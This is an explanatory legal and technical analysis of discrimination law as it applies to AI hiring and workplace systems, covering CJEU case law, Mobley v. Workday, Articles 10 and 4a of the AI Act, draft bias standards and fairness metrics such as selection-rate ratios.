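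### Who has to prove it

Someone who brings a discrimination claim must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. *Danfoss* (1989) shows how this helps people who cannot see how a system works. The Danish manufacturer paid supplements for flexibility and training, among other things, and its staff could not tell how it calculated them. A union showed that men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a worker shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

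A rejected applicant may struggle to use the *Danfoss* rule against an opaque system that ranks applicants, because the union in that case had average pay figures and an applicant rarely knows who else applied. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, without an interview and would not disclose whether it had hired someone else. In *Meister* (2012) the Court held that the equality directives gave her no right to that information. It added that a national court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information when it decides whether to presume discrimination.

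Data protection law can fill part of this gap. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose. The right to an explanation covers only certain automated decisions, and an explanation of one person's score does not show how other people fared. Public equality bodies may be able to obtain more information. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains that Article 77 of the AI Act lets designated bodies request the provider's documentation and ask for further testing if it is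 insufficient.

A claimant does not always need statistics. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian door-fitting firm said publicly that the firm would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court held that this was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. It also held that such statements were enough to shift the burden of proof, so the firm had to show that its hiring practice was different. A recruiter's written instruction to a chatbot to "prefer candidates under 35" could be similar evidence. The directives also treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination.

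### When an aim justifies the disadvantage

The usual test of justification comes from *Bilka* (1986). A German department store gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least fifteen years out of twenty. This rule excluded far more women than men. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The Court held that the policy had to meet a real need of the business and be both appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

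In principle, filling a Saturday shift is a real need. A rule against part-timers is appropriate only if it helps to fill the shift, and necessary only if no less harmful method, such as extra pay for Saturdays, would work as well. The Court held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that an employer cannot justify discrimination merely by showing that avoiding it would cost more. In *CHEZ*, the company had raised the meters to prevent tampering and illegal connections, which the Court accepted as a legitimate aim. But it told the Bulgarian court to check whether other methods could achieve the same result, since other electricity companies had apparently gone back to ordinary meters and protected them by technical means.

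The justification for using a score depends on the job, which is the hardest part for a provider. A high score may predict success in telephone sales but be useless for choosing warehouse staff. The provider can document what its score measures and for which jobs it has evidence, and it can compare the ranker with less harmful versions. The employer still has to show why it needed the score for its vacancy. A provider that promises a "bias-free" tool for every kind of job cannot know that the promise is true.

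### Three workplace systems

The first system is a CV ranker that uses sex as an input because this made its predictions slightly more accurate. If it gives a woman a lower score than a man with an otherwise identical application, it treats her less favourably because of her sex, which is direct discrimination. Greater accuracy is no defence, and the exception for occupational requirements would not cover a ranker for general use. The Court was similarly strict about insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics.

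A provider might instead use sex to add points to women's scores in jobs where they are underrepresented. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted one that allowed each candidate to be assessed individually. A fixed bonus looks much more like the rule in *Kalanke*. Using sex only to check the results for bias is different because it changes nobody's score.

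The second system marks down every CV with a gap of two years. If more women than men have such gaps because they stopped work to raise children, the rule indirectly disadvantages women. The employer may have a legitimate aim, such as finding people with up-to-date skills. A gap could be some evidence that a specialist in fast-changing software has outdated skills, but it is probably worthless as evidence about a shelf stacker. Even for the specialist, a short skills test or a recent certificate would show current skills more directly, so the penalty would be hard to defend as necessary.

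The law gives stronger protection to women whose CV gaps come from pregnancy or maternity leave. Under Directive 2006/54, any less favourable treatment of a woman related to pregnancy or maternity leave is discrimination, and the employer cannot justify it as a neutral rule. Maternity leave often leaves no gap on a CV because the job continues, but a parser may create one if it treats "on leave" as the end of a job. A gap may also reflect a long illness. The provider should therefore find out why people have gaps before it decides what the penalty for gaps measures.

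A real case involved the third kind of system, which ranks riders by availability. Until November 2020, Deliveroo's Italian riders booked delivery slots through software that opened to them at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00 on Mondays. Riders with the best records for reliability and for working at peak times chose first. Missing a booked session, or cancelling less than 24 hours ahead, lowered a rider's reliability score and could move the rider to a later time, when few good slots remained. Three union organisations sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Bologna tribunal found indirect discrimination. Deliveroo had treated riders who were on strike, ill or looking after a child the same as riders who simply did not turn up. It had made exceptions for injuries at work and technical faults, which showed that it could have taken reasons into account. It also failed to explain precisely how the ranking worked.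 The tribunal ordered it to pay the unions €50,000.

Under the *Bilka* test, filling slots reliably is a real need, but the penalty was broader than that need required. Deliveroo could have excused absences for protected reasons, or asked riders to confirm their slots shortly before the slots began. In *Danfoss*, the Court similarly accepted that an employer may reward adaptability to irregular hours if it shows that such adaptability is important for the worker's specific tasks.

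The Bologna order is well known, but it gives limited support to claims outside Italy. The tribunal relied mainly on strikes and treated union activity as a protected belief. In *SCRL* (2022), a case about a headscarf at a Belgian housing company, the Court of Justice stated that "religion or belief" in the directive does not include trade-union beliefs. Outside Italy, a rider may therefore need to show a disadvantage linked to sex or disability, or rely on the separate right to strike. After *Bervidi*, a rider who cancels a shift to care for a disabled child has a stronger case than in 2020.

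### Whether a proxy discriminates directly or indirectly

A model that isn't given a person's sex can still use information that stands in for it, called a proxy. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that had learned from past CVs to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Lawyers disagree about whether such a result is direct or indirect discrimination, and the distinction determines whether the employer may try to justify it.

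Under the conventional view, the use of most proxies is assessed as indirect discrimination. A word, a postcode or a career gap is neutral on its face, so the legal test is whether its use harms one group more than another. Meding similarly describes indirect discrimination as the use of seemingly neutral attributes that rely on a protected one. Using a feature that correlates with a protected ground may therefore be lawful if the feature also measures something relevant. For instance, a requirement for fluent German may exclude more people of foreign origin but still be necessary for a call centre in Hamburg.

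Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers apply this category too readily. The Court already treats some criteria as inseparable from a protected ground. In *Dekker* (1990) it held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *Hay* (2013) it applied similar reasoning to a benefit for married employees when French law did not let same-sex couples marry. On this approach the word "women's" comes close to a direct criterion, though not a perfect one, since a man may have coached a women's football team.

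*CHEZ* supports a second way to show direct discrimination. The Court held that the high meters would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept them for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most people in the district, even though the rule mentioned only the district and also affected residents who were not Roma. In *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab*, a Danish law required some housing areas to reduce their share of public family homes, and selected them partly by the proportion of residents from "non-Western" countries. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, considered this direct discrimination. In December 2025 the Court explained how the law could discriminate directly or indirectly, and left the decision to the Danish court.

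These cases depend on why people adopted a rule, and a model has no reasons in that sense. One could instead look at why a feature has its weight. If the word "women's" lowers a score only because past recruiters rejected women, the model has learned their preference. Treating the word as neutral would then let the employer try to justify what it could never have justified if the recruiters had done it openly. A useful check is whether the feature predicts job performance among women and men separately. If it predicts performance only because it separates women from men, it adds only information about sex to the score. If it predicts performance within both groups, the case for treating its use as indirect discrimination is much stronger. The check fails if the measure of performance is biased, for example because it comes from the same recruiters.

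The Court of Justice has not settled whether using machine-learned proxies is direct or indirect discrimination. A cautious provider would remove features whose effect depends on separating groups, and try to justify only those that measure something the job needs. The distinction matters less for age, because direct differences in treatment can also be justified.

### The four-fifths guideline and *Mobley v. Workday*

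EU law sets no numerical threshold at which a difference becomes unlawful, but American practice has a well-known threshold of four-fifths. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, four US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who succeed. If the rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, the ratio is 75%, which is below the 80% threshold.

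The guideline does not define discrimination, and meeting it does not protect an employer from liability. A smaller difference can still count against the employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a disparity by showing that the selection method relates to the job. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, but private lawsuits continue.

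The most closely watched of these is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns whether the vendor of hiring software can itself be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in 2026 under the title *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The company denies wrongdoing and argues that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

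In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case against Workday, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). It rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency" but found it plausible that employers had made it their agent by delegating the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court applied a lenient standard and provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue their age claims together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

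Three rulings in 2026 mostly favoured the applicants. In March, Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants against disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma for lack of facts, but let the plaintiff amend it. The new complaint alleges that Workday's software picks up employment gaps and medical leave that correlate with illness. In June, she allowed that claim and most of the claims under Californian law to proceed, and treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct as an agent (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

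In September the applicants asked for permission to sue as a class for discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

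According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data from the pre-trial exchange of evidence contains no ages. If that is right, nobody can calculate a selection-rate ratio for age from that data. A European claimant could face the same problem. It is also unsettled in Europe whether the vendor or only the employer would have to answer the claim. The directives' rules on selection criteria apply to "all persons", which could include a provider that sets those criteria, but national laws differ.

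### Whether EU law should have a threshold

A fixed threshold would make it harder for a provider to decide after seeing its results that they are good enough. Small employers could apply it without hiring a statistician, and authorities could compare products. It would suit Article 9, which requires providers to set their metrics and thresholds before testing. Mittelstadt points out that harmonised standards will shape the statistical evidence that providers produce, so if the law sets no threshold, the standards may well set one in practice.

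However, a single ratio also depends on things that have little to do with fairness. If an employer shortlists five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, but picking the eight at random would produce a result at least this favourable to men about one time in three. With larger groups, a ranker that shortlists 20% of 10,000 men and 16% of 10,000 women just meets the four-fifths guideline, although 400 more women would have been shortlisted at the men's rate. The result can also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In *Seymour-Smith*, women qualified for protection at 89% of the men's rate, which would meet the guideline, but they were 38% more likely than men to be left unprotected.

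A threshold also cannot show whether a difference is justified. A large gap may be lawful if the job requires a qualification that fewer members of one group hold. Even a small gap may be unlawful if it serves no purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2021 that the Court's case-by-case approach therefore cannot be automated, and proposed a common statistic to inform judges without setting a limit.

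A numerical threshold is better used to trigger an investigation. A provider could commit in advance to investigate any gap above a certain size, and to deal with smaller gaps whose cause it knows. The fault with scanned CVs shows why the second commitment is needed. Older applicants got through at 99.7% of the younger applicants' rate, which would meet any proposed threshold, yet the provider could still fix the fault with a correction screen.

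## How training and test data are examined for bias

The fault with scanned CVs may well have started in the provider's data. If the provider developed its parser using files that applicants had exported from a word processor, the data contained hardly any scans. Article 10 of the AI Act addresses such problems. It covers training data, which the provider uses to fit the model; validation data, which it uses to adjust the settings; and test data, which it sets aside for an independent evaluation before the first sale.

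The current text of Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to examine training, validation and testing data for "possible biases" that are likely to have certain harmful effects (paragraph 2, point (f)). Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The provider therefore has to act before anyone can show that a bias has harmed someone.

The Act does not define bias. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, shows that the word could cover a calculation error, a training set with too many men, or a dating app with few users from some ethnic groups. Developers usually use it to mean a prejudice concerning certain groups or individuals. Point (f) limits the duty to biases with certain effects, whatever their source.

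### Health and safety, fundamental rights, discrimination

The effects in point (f) are harm to health and safety, a negative impact on fundamental rights, and discrimination that EU law prohibits. Because "or" joins them, any one is enough, so a bias can require correction even if it does not lead to prohibited discrimination.

Suppose a warehouse gives its forklift drivers wristbands that measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and sound an alarm when a driver gets drowsy. If nobody in the training recordings had tattooed wrists, the wristband may misread the pulse of drivers who do and fail to sound the alarm. This bias can cause a crash, even though no equality directive protects people with tattoos.

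Bias might affect privacy in software that monitors a company's chat messages and hides private ones from supervisors. Its developers labelled messages from office staff, who write in full sentences. Night-shift workers at a depot, a group not defined by a protected ground, write in abbreviations and running jokes. The software mistakes these for talk about work, so supervisors read far more of the night-shift workers' private conversations.

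Interview software that transcribes spoken answers and scores the text is likely to cause prohibited discrimination if it makes more transcription mistakes with foreign accents. Applicants of some ethnic origins then do worse, and an employer would struggle to justify scores based on inaccurate transcripts.

These cases are invented, but a provider that compared only protected groups would miss the first two. Providers also have to look for people the data describe poorly for other reasons, such as the shift they work or the way they write.

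### Examining the data behind a CV ranker

Suppose the provider trained its ranker on 50,000 applications that German retailers and logistics firms received between 2019 and 2024. Article 10 requires the provider to look at where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The employers collected the applications to fill vacancies, so the provider must check whether the GDPR allows it to reuse them to build software.

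Where the data came from can also show who is missing from it. If an employer's online form did not work with a screen reader, some blind applicants gave up and left no record. The provider could not discover this by studying the 50,000 applications and would have to ask the employers how their forms worked.

Providers also examine the labels, which are the answers that the model learns to predict. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. In this example, the label is whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. A provider that calls this label "suitability" is assuming that recruiters judged applicants well.

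Labels taken from past hiring decisions can be badly biased. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and 400 of each were suitable. Recruiters invited 80% of the suitable men but only 60% of the suitable women, and nobody unsuitable. The labels then mark 320 men and 240 women as good applicants. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would pass over 80 suitable men and 160 suitable women, yet it would score 100% in testing because the test data carry the same labels. This is called label bias, and a larger sample of the same decisions would not correct it.

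Using job performance as the label instead would limit the data to people the employer hired, and supervisors' ratings may reflect the same preferences as the recruiters' invitations. A cheaper way to check the invitations is to have two trained assessors rate a few hundred old applications against written job requirements, with names and other signs of sex removed. If the assessors find men and women equally suitable, the provider has good reason to distrust the invitations.

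Under Article 10(3), the data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom customers will use the system. For a ranker, these people are applicants, who may differ considerably from the general population. Van Bekkum describes the same problem in an audit of a Dutch system for checking student grants. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode were of little use because they described residents, while the auditors needed data on students who had received a grant.

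Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will be used. A provider can learn little about Portuguese CVs or hotel kitchens from data on German shops. Van Bekkum doubts that a single system can serve employers in several countries, and thinks that the developer may have to fine-tune it for each country with the employers' help. This would be expensive, and it is harder to avoid if the provider advertises its ranker for the whole of Europe.

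Even a representative sample can contain too few people from a small group. If 0.4% of applicants have Syrian diplomas, a representative test set of 10,000 CVs contains only 40 from that group. Even if the system made no errors on those 40, its true error rate for the group could still be about 7%. The provider can add more of these CVs from other sources, because Article 10 allows providers to meet its requirements with a combination of data sets.

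Providers also have to decide how to handle missing values within a record. Article 10 requires data to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and filling a gap carelessly can do more harm than leaving it. For example, some older job applicants leave out dates to avoid revealing their age. If the software counts a job without dates as zero years of experience, it underestimates how experienced these applicants are. It would be safer to mark the value as unknown and have a recruiter ask the applicant.

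To correct the label bias, the provider could reweight the training data. In the example, it would count each invited woman as 1.33 people and each rejected woman as 0.89, which gives women the same overall invitation rate as men. But the 160 suitable women whom recruiters overlooked would still serve as examples of bad applicants. If most of them had worked part time, the model would still give lower scores for part-time work. Replacing the labels with the assessors' ratings would address this directly, but it costs more.

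Reweighting also changes applicants' scores, so it is legally closer to the fixed bonus for women discussed earlier than a check would be. A provider can argue that it is correcting a faulty measurement if it has evidence that the old labels understated women's suitability; otherwise, it is only assuming that women and men should be invited at equal rates.

The provider should test the corrected model on applications that the assessors have rated. A fairer model would look less accurate if it were tested against the old invitations, because its choices would differ from the recruiters' in the cases the recruiters got wrong.

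### When a system trains on its own results

Point (f) singles out cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Software that allocates work can easily create such a feedback loop, because its assignments determine who gets the chance to do well.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 priority orders a week, each of which earns the picker a bonus. Ten men and ten women pick them and would do equally well with equal practice. A former supervisor gave the men 60 of these orders and the women 40. New software learns from the records and shares out each week's orders in proportion to the number that each group completed on time the week before. (Real software would score individuals, but group totals keep the arithmetic short.)

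If practice made no difference, the split would stay at 60 to 40, and the software would preserve the supervisor's preference. Suppose instead that practice helps, so that each group completes 60% of its orders on time, plus half a percentage point for every order it receives that week.

| Round | Orders for men | Men's on-time rate | Orders for women | Women's on-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
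| 1 | 60 | 90% | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 63 | 91.5% | 37 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 66 | 93% | 34 | 77% |

In the first round, the men complete 54 orders on time and the women 32. The men therefore get 54/86 of the next 100 orders, or 63. After the third round, they would get 70.

By the third round, the women's on-time rate is 16 points lower than the men's. A search for errors would find nothing, because every record is correct. The employer could defend the unequal bonuses by pointing to a real difference in performance, even though its own software had widened that difference.

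A small design change reverses the drift. If the software shares out orders in proportion to each group's on-time *rate*, the men get 53 orders in the second round and 51 in the third. The warehouse could also assign some orders at random, which would give practice to people the software tends to pass over and produce data about them.

The provider cannot find this loop in data from before the first sale, because the software has not yet assigned anything. The provider has to simulate a few rounds, as above, or run a pilot. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Human decisions can also create a loop. If recruiters hire from the ranker's shortlists and the provider retrains the ranker on those hires, the ranker's past scores influence its new training labels.

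### Demographic data and Article 4a

To compare outcomes for men and women, the provider must know each person's sex. It often knows applicants' sex and age, and it can use them under the ordinary rules of the GDPR. Disability, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation are special categories of data, which the GDPR in principle forbids organisations to process. Explicit consent is one exception, but it is often invalid where one side has much more power, because consent must be given freely and a job applicant may fear being rejected for refusing.

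Leaving these characteristics out of the data does not help if the system uses proxies for them, and proxies can be hard to spot. In van Bekkum's version of the Dutch grant case, a system uses students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' address to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. Together, these data may predict ethnicity even if no single one does. To check this, the auditor needs to know the ethnicity of at least some students.

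The AI Act therefore contains an exception, which the EU AI Act's *Recital 70* bases on a substantial public interest in protecting people from discrimination. Until July 2026 it stood in Article 10(5). It is now in Article 4a, reproduced in the EU AI Act's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct the biases covered by Article 10, on six conditions:

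1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider technically limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
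5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's data protection records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Van Bekkum analyses the earlier text, but these conditions are nearly unchanged. He interprets "strictly necessary" using the Court of Justice's data protection cases, and concludes that the provider must define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. Comparing the parser's error rates for blind and sighted applicants is a specific purpose, while "looking for bias" would be too vague. A sample of applicants may be enough for that comparison.

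He identifies three weaknesses in the old exception. It covered only providers, although the effects of a system depend heavily on how employers use it. It also covered only biases in the development data sets, not those that come from the algorithm or the workplace. Finally, the Act did not specify which biases providers had to remove.

The 2026 amendment dealt with the first weakness. Article 4a(2) now also covers employers that use high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this is because deployers can cause bias too. A supermarket, for example, might do so by writing its own screening questions. The same six conditions apply, and the paragraph expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

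If it does check, the fourth condition stops it from sending the sensitive records to the provider. It could presumably send error rates for each group if the groups are too large to identify anyone. The fifth condition makes repeated checks difficult, because a provider that has deleted its data must collect new data when it retrains the model. Van Bekkum sees this as deliberate, because legislators wanted to prevent providers from monitoring sensitive data continuously.

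The paragraph for providers of high-risk systems is still limited to data sets because it refers to the examination under Article 10, while the one for employers refers to bias detection in general. Read literally, this may oddly give an employer more freedom to examine a live system than the company that built it. The provider can partly get around this limit by running the finished model on its test data, which will also expose many biases that come from the algorithm.

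In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle but objected to its wording. The European Commission had proposed to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The two bodies asked for the stricter test throughout, and the final text has it. They also wanted to limit the exception for systems that are not high-risk to cases where the possible harm is "sufficiently serious". The final text omits those words but requires a likely effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, or a risk of prohibited discrimination. The two bodies also asked for examples, and the recital gives one, about tools that score applications for public permits.

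Organisations that use Article 4a must still follow the rest of the GDPR, which includes informing people, using as little data as possible and having a lawful ground under Article 6. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, since Article 10 obliges providers to look for bias. But an employer that checks voluntarily has no such obligation, and a provider's obligation starts only on 2 December 2027. Recital 9 states that providers should be able to use Article 4a while they prepare and calls the article a "legal basis", which suggests that legislators thought it a sufficient ground. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that a rule worded with "may" would leave this uncertain.

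For now, a cautious company might therefore rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing data. People can object to such processing, and van Bekkum warns that if too many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

### When demographic data are missing

The first condition requires a provider to consider substitutes before it collects sensitive data. The usual substitutes are volunteer panels, inferred characteristics and synthetic data, and each introduces a different error.

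Volunteers on a panel report their own characteristics, so their individual answers are fairly reliable, but they may not represent all applicants. Suppose the ranker shortlists 20% of 1,000 disabled applicants and 30% of the others, and the provider then asks everyone to join a panel. Among disabled applicants, 30% of those shortlisted agree, but only 10% of those rejected do, because they see little reason to trust the company. The panel then contains 60 successful disabled applicants and 80 unsuccessful ones, a success rate of 43%. If the other applicants' willingness to join does not depend on their result, their success rate in the panel is still about 30%, so disabled applicants appear to do better than the others when they actually do worse. Recruiting the panel before anyone knows the results removes this error, but volunteers may still be more confident or better educated than other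 applicants.

The provider could instead infer ethnic origin from names or addresses, but misclassifying people usually hides part of the difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the ranker shortlists 20% of them and 30% of the rest. An inference method that is right 80% of the time for both groups would place 2,600 people in the minority, 1,800 of them wrongly. The apparent shortlisting rates would be 26.9% and 29.7%, so the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to less than three. The method may instead exaggerate the gap if the ranker marks down typically foreign names, because the people whose origin is easiest to infer are then also the ones marked down most.

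A provider that guesses people's ethnicity to test for bias could correct its estimate of the bias if it knew the error rates of those guesses. Measuring the error rates requires a sample of people whose ethnicity is known, so the provider still needs some sensitive data. Guessing someone's ethnic origin may itself count as processing special category data, because the Court of Justice has held that the protection covers data that reveal such characteristics indirectly.

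Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Van Bekkum points out that a provider still needs a representative sample of real people to create them, and may need the exception to collect it. The synthetic records contain no new information about those people. For example, a generator could use a sample with 12 wheelchair users to produce records of 10,000 more. If a test on those records found no errors, the error rate for wheelchair users would seem to be below 0.03%, but data from 12 real people can only show that it is below about 22%.

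A small panel recruited in advance is probably the best substitute for data on disability, because obstacles differ from person to person and volunteers can describe them. Inference is more useful as a rough first check for ethnic origin in large groups. A gap that appears even though inference mixes the groups is worth investigating, but a small gap proves little. Synthetic CVs are useful for testing layouts and rare combinations of qualifications, but they are poor evidence of how often real applicants encounter a fault. A provider that works out the errors of these substitutes for its own system also has most of the explanation that the sixth condition requires.

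### The draft standard on bias

European standards bodies are writing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft covers how to assess and treat bias in any data used to build or evaluate a system, and bias that results from design choices in the algorithm. It therefore goes further than Article 10, which concerns the data sets. A model can treat groups differently even with good data, for example because its developers trained it to minimise the average error and a small group hardly affects the average.

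The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the draft standard as addressing bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. A provider that deliberately marks down applicants for career gaps might therefore argue that the standard does not cover the effect on women, because that effect is part of its specification. Article 10 contains no such exclusion, and indirect discrimination does not require intent.

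A companion draft, prEN 18284, defines measures of how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is. According to ETUC, the committee reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the European Commission by 15 June. Confidentiality rules apply to the committee's work, and it is not clear from the public descriptions whether the draft sets any numerical limits or which groups providers must compare.

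In the meantime, providers can use two documents from CEN-CENELEC. The technical report *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) covers bias at every stage from data collection to use, and the technical specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to treat it in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. Neither is a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

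### Models that the provider did not train

Many providers now build on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, that another company trained. The provider of a CV ranker might write instructions for the model and perhaps fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). The provider can examine those examples and its own test data, but usually not the text on which the model was first trained, because the supplier does not disclose that text in enough detail.

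It is not entirely clear how Article 10 applies to a provider that only writes instructions for a model trained by another company. For systems developed without training techniques, the article covers only the test data. The provider could claim this lighter treatment because it trained nothing itself. But its system relies on a trained model, and the duty would mean little if a company could avoid most of it by buying the model from someone else. On either reading, the provider must examine its test data.

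Clean fine-tuning data are weak evidence that the finished system is unbiased. Suppose a provider fine-tunes a model on 5,000 applications, with equal numbers of men and women and carefully checked labels. The model may still associate certain first names or career paths with lower competence, because it learned to do so from the text it was originally trained on. Van Bekkum notes that bias can enter both in the original model and in later development. A new provider that fine-tunes a model should therefore check for bias from both sources.

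The test data need more care than usual. If the provider takes sample CVs from a public website, the model's training data may already include them, along with comments on how good they were, in which case the test is not independent. Newly written CVs avoid this, and the provider can vary them to find out which details change the score. The provider also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model, because the old results apply to a model that the ranker no longer uses.

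## How unequal outcomes between groups are measured

Good data do not guarantee that a finished system treats groups alike, so the provider also has to run the system and compare its results across groups. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. Researchers have proposed many measures, called fairness metrics. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, cite a survey that counted 91 definitions of fairness just for systems that sort people into classes. A provider needs only a few of these metrics, but even those few can give conflicting results for the same shortlist.

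Suppose the provider of the CV ranker tests it on 1,000 applications, 400 from women and 600 from men. The ranker shortlists 60 of the women and 120 of the men.

### Selection rates

The simplest measures compare each group's chance of success:

Selection rate = shortlisted applicants in the group / all applicants in the group

Selection-rate ratio = women's selection rate / men's selection rate

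Difference in selection rates = men's selection rate − women's selection rate

The ranker shortlisted 60 of 400 women (15%) and 120 of 600 men (20%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, below the American four-fifths guideline, and the difference is five percentage points. At the men's rate, the ranker would have shortlisted 80 women, 20 more than it did.

The provider should report both the ratio and the difference, because either can mislead on its own. Rates of 1% and 2% are one percentage point apart, but one group has twice the other's chance of the outcome. Rates of 85% and 90% are five points apart, as in the example, but their ratio is 0.94.

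Selection rates are the most direct evidence of whether the ranker puts women at a "particular disadvantage". Courts sometimes use the same numbers to compare the make-up of the successful and unsuccessful groups instead. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, write this comparison as D > A, where D is the protected group's share of the disadvantaged people and A is its share of the advantaged people. In the example, women are 340 of the 820 rejected applicants (D = 41%) and 60 of the 180 shortlisted ones (A = 33%). D is larger than A whenever a group has a lower selection rate than everyone else, so both calculations detect the same gap.

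The Court of Justice has often seemed to apply a stricter test, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance (D > 50% > A). The protected group must make up more than half of the disadvantaged people and less than half of the advantaged people. In *Nolte* (1995), an Advocate General thought that even 60% of the disadvantaged would probably be too low. If the ranker had given all 180 places to men, women would still be 400 of the 820 rejected applicants, or 49%, and the test would not detect a disparity. Wachter and colleagues urge courts to use D > A instead, because negative dominance protects a group less the smaller it is.

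Their argument is convincing, but D > A can miss the effect of a single rule. In *Bilka*, women received 81.3% of the store's pensions and made up 72% of its staff, so women as a whole did not appear disadvantaged. But the Court looked only at the part-timers whom the rule excluded. A provider should likewise check the effect of each important criterion, such as a penalty for part-time work, as well as the final shortlist.

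### Whether the gap could be chance

A different thousand applicants would have produced slightly different rates. The usual test divides the gap by the variation one would expect from chance:

z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/400 + 1/600)) ≈ 2.0

Here 0.18 is the selection rate for all applicants together. If sex made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 4% of samples. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if this percentage is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96, so the gap is only just significant.

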